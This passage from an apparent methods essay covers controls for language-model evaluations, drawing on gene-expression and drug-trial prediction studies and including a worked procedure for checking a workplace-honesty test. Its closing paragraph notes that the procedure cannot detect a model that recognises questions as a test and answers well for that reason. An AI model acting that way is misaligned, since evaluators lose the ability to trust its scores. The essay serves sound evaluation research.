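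| Method | Will the gene change? Overall | Within genes | Up or down? Overall | Within genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.797 | 0.500 |
| AROMA | 0.862 | 0.517 | 0.727 | 0.603 |
| SUMMER | 0.756 | 0.583 | 0.822 | 0.702 |

The baseline beat both language-model methods at predicting whether a gene would change, but SUMMER beat the baseline at predicting the direction. An evaluator who looked only at the overall scores for change would have missed that SUMMER was the best of the three at telling treatments apart.

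A counting baseline also did well at forecasting drug trials. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (Siu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked six open models which proteins would enter their first clinical trial as drug targets for a given disease in a given year. The baseline counted the related diseases for which each protein had already been a target in a trial. It reached an AUROC of 0.754, while the models scored between 0.719 and 0.769 without extra evidence. Every wrong candidate had been in a trial for at least one related disease, so the baseline could not succeed just by rejecting untried proteins.

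### What each control needs

| Control | What it needs | Can language-model evaluation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Test items and a feature or partial input to try | Yes, but a weak baseline can miss shortcuts |
| Incremental value | Answers to each item, or scores for many models | Usually for items, less often for models |
| Matched negatives | A measured feature, with overlap between right and wrong cases | Yes, for features that someone has listed |
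| Rewiring | A property to preserve and a way to shuffle the rest | For prompts made of separate records, rarely for ordinary text |
| Retraining on scrambled data | The training data and enough computing power | For small models and fine-tuning |
| Unseen-entity split | A record of what the model has read | For open training data, and partly for recent events |

A simple baseline is the easiest control to transfer to language models, but it needs a list of shortcuts to check, and nobody can list every possible shortcut in a written test. A partial-input baseline doesn't need a list, but it finds only the shortcuts its model can detect, as with Ovcharov's law questions.

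A baseline can also predict the model's answers instead of the right ones, which gives evidence about whether the model uses a shortcut. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. They then predicted the models' choices from the order of the names, their popularity and their association with words like "longest". For the smallest models, these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own length estimates did. For larger models, the length estimates were more useful predictors than they were for small ones.

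Comparing answers item by item also shows what a language model adds to a count-based baseline. AROMA agreed with the baseline on 96.77% of its decisions about whether a gene would change, and its accuracy was 0.70 percentage points lower. Because there are only two possible answers, each disagreement either corrects a baseline error or introduces a new one. Disagreements made up 3.23% of decisions, and new errors exceeded corrections by 0.70 percentage points, so about 1.3% of decisions were corrections and 2.0% were new errors. AROMA was therefore right in only 39% of the cases where it disagreed with the baseline.

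The overall AUROCs that Siu and colleagues report cannot show whether the language models add any predictive information beyond the trial count. Testing incremental value across whole models is even harder because it requires many models, and Wang and colleagues used 22 or fewer, too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably.

### Matching without a complete list

Lehmann and colleagues also built a matched test set. For each comparison, they recorded whether the larger item was the more popular one, whether it came first in the prompt, whether word associations favoured it, and whether the model's own figures favoured it. They sampled the same number of comparisons from each of the 16 combinations. Accuracy was still about 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when the larger item was the more popular one, but the order of the names usually had a larger effect.

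The rarest combination limits the size of such a set, and the overlap condition fails if one combination never occurs. Lehmann and colleagues also warn that the method protects only against the cues they measured.

Scoring within genes controls for shortcuts without requiring a list of them. When every comparison involves the same gene, its variance, fame and name length stay constant, as does any other property of the gene that nobody thought to measure. Balepur and Rudinger do the same for multiple choice by pairing questions that have the same options. A cue in the part that changes could still give the answer away, but this approach is the best available response to unlisted shortcuts.

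The way wrong candidates are selected can mislead here, as it did in link prediction. In an earlier version of their study, Siu and colleagues excluded from the wrong candidates any protein that later entered a trial for any disease. This rule used future information, and the wrong candidates it left in earlier years were easier to reject. The models' performance appeared to decline over time, and so did that of a ranking that used no model. With a corrected rule, the models' performance still declined slightly, but not significantly more than the trial count's.

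### Shuffling a prompt

Rewiring works because network scientists agree on what a node's degree is and can preserve it exactly while changing everything else. Ordinary text has no property like this that everyone agrees on. Shuffling the words of a question preserves its vocabulary but destroys its grammar. If only the nouns are replaced, the question stays grammatical, but what it is about changes. If a model does worse after either change, the cause may be the loss of meaning or just the strangeness of the new text.

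This obstacle is smaller when a prompt consists of separate records. SUMMER's prompts list related experiments and their outcomes, so Zheng and colleagues could swap outcomes between experiments without changing the number of "up" and "down" labels. The swap lowered balanced accuracy within genes from 0.670 to 0.622 in one cell line. When they moved each experiment's name together with its outcome, so that only the order of the pairs changed, accuracy was 0.665. The model was therefore using the link between each experiment and its outcome, as well as any information in the label counts.

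The team could swap outcomes in only 1,332 of the 4,121 prompts and left the rest unchanged, so the remaining 0.622 does not measure what the label counts contribute.

*An auditable agentic pipeline for variant-to-gene prioritisation, validated against orthogonal functional evidence* (2026) uses a similar design for a model that picks the gene behind a trait. One prompt contains only the trait and the candidate genes' names, which makes it a partial-input baseline. Another reassigns the evidence among the genes so that none keeps its own. A model that ignores the evidence would do equally well on both prompts, while a model that follows the evidence would choose whichever gene now has the strongest support. These controls require no retraining, but they test only how a model uses its prompt, not what it learned in training.

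### Retraining and unseen cases

Bernett and colleagues could retrain protein predictors on rewired links because the predictors were small and their data public. Retraining a leading language model on scrambled text would cost an evaluator far too much, and evaluators usually have no access to the training text. Kandpal and colleagues came closest by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the model had learned the answers from those documents.

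Their experiment deleted text instead of scrambling it, and removed about 30% of the training data, so it tests whether the documents matter but not which of their properties is responsible. Fine-tuning takes less compute and allows controls that are closer to scrambling. For example, an evaluator can fine-tune one copy of a model on real examples and another on the same examples with shuffled labels. Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuning on harmless data served a similar purpose in the study of emergent misalignment.

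Undisclosed training data makes it hard to test a model on unseen cases, but researchers can still estimate popularity from public text. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents in five collections of text and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the counts, so a public collection can show roughly which facts are common in a private one. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) likewise estimates the popularity of biomedical terms from public articles. When the training data is open, researchers can trace a model's knowledge to the text it learned from, and *LMEnt* (2025) provides tools for doing this with small models.

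An estimate of a fact's popularity is enough for matching, but it can't prove that the fact is new to a model, because one document in the model's private training data may contain it. Dates can partly solve this problem. Siu and colleagues compared trials that began before and after each model's training data ended. Any drop in AUROC on the later trials was at most 0.035, so the models had not relied much on remembering the trials. The training cutoff dates are only approximate for four of the six models.

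Recent events also tend to involve familiar entities. The first trial of a protein for a disease may be new, but the model has usually read about both. In Park and Marcotte's terms, these are mostly C1 pairs, so the model cannot recall the pair but can still use the popularity of the protein and the disease. Trial count, which is one measure of popularity, has an AUROC of 0.754.

Retrieved evidence can reveal the answer to a model even when the test cases are newer than its training data. When Siu and colleagues gave Gemma 2-9B evidence from before the year in question, it scored 0.728 on trials from after its training data ended. With evidence from the newest database it scored 0.943, but that evidence usually included a record of the trial it had to predict. A test of unseen cases therefore needs a date limit on everything the model can read, including search results.

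### A procedure for one alignment test

Suppose a test of workplace honesty has 400 questions. Each describes a situation and asks the model to pick the honest action from four options. A new model scores 80%. An evaluator could check the result as follows.

1. State the claim. A multiple-choice score can support "the model recognises the honest action from the situation", but not "the model is honest".
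2. List surface features of the options, such as length, position, cautious tone and words like "admit" or "tell". Ask someone who did not write the test to add to the list.
3. Run the baselines. Include a trivial agent that always picks the same letter, a classifier that uses all the listed features, and several strong models that see only the options. Fine-tune at least one of them on part of the test and score it on the rest. Suppose the best baseline scores 45%.
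4. Match the options. Keep the questions in which the listed features do not favour the honest action, and check that the classifier scores close to 25% on them. If every honest option contains "tell", matching is impossible and the test needs new questions.
5. Rewrite the situations so that a different one of the same four actions becomes honest. For example, "say nothing more" may be honest if the employee has already reported the mistake. Give credit only when the model gets both versions right, which no fixed choice can do.
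6. Exchange situations between unrelated questions. A model that still picks the original answers about as often as before is ignoring the situations.
7. Have new writers produce more questions after the model's release, in settings that the first set did not cover, and keep them private.
8. If enough models are available, test whether the score predicts honest behaviour in realistic tasks better than general capability already does.
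9. Publish the raw score, every baseline, the number of questions left after matching, the scores on matched and paired questions, and the answers to each question.

The report can also rescale the score as *Agent in a Bottle* does. With s for the model's score, b for the baseline's and a maximum of 1, the result is

(s − b) / (1 − b) = (0.80 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.64.

The model must have correctly answered at least 35 of every 55 questions the baseline missed, so its accuracy on those questions was at least 0.64. This figure is not the share of all questions that the model solved without shortcuts.

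With 400 questions, sampling error alone gives the rescaled score a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.71, even if the baseline's score is exact. The choice of baseline can matter more. If a stronger baseline scored 60%, the same model's rescaled score would fall to 0.50.

*Agent in a Bottle* rescales scores against an uninformative baseline. On its task of detecting AI-written text, the baseline gives every document the same confidence and has an AUROC of 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.822 becomes (0.822 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.64. The honesty test also produced 0.64, but the two figures are not comparable because this one does not account for any shortcuts in the texts. A rescaled score should always appear with a description of its baseline.

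The procedure cannot detect a model that recognises the questions as a test and answers well for that reason, because every version looks like a test. It can also miss a cue that works only when a model sees the situation and the options together, like Feng and colleagues' letter code, if the writers repeat the cue in their rewritten and new questions. It cannot find errors in the answer key either. If the writers wrongly treat every disclosure as honest, a model that makes the same mistake will score well on the original, matched and rewritten questions.
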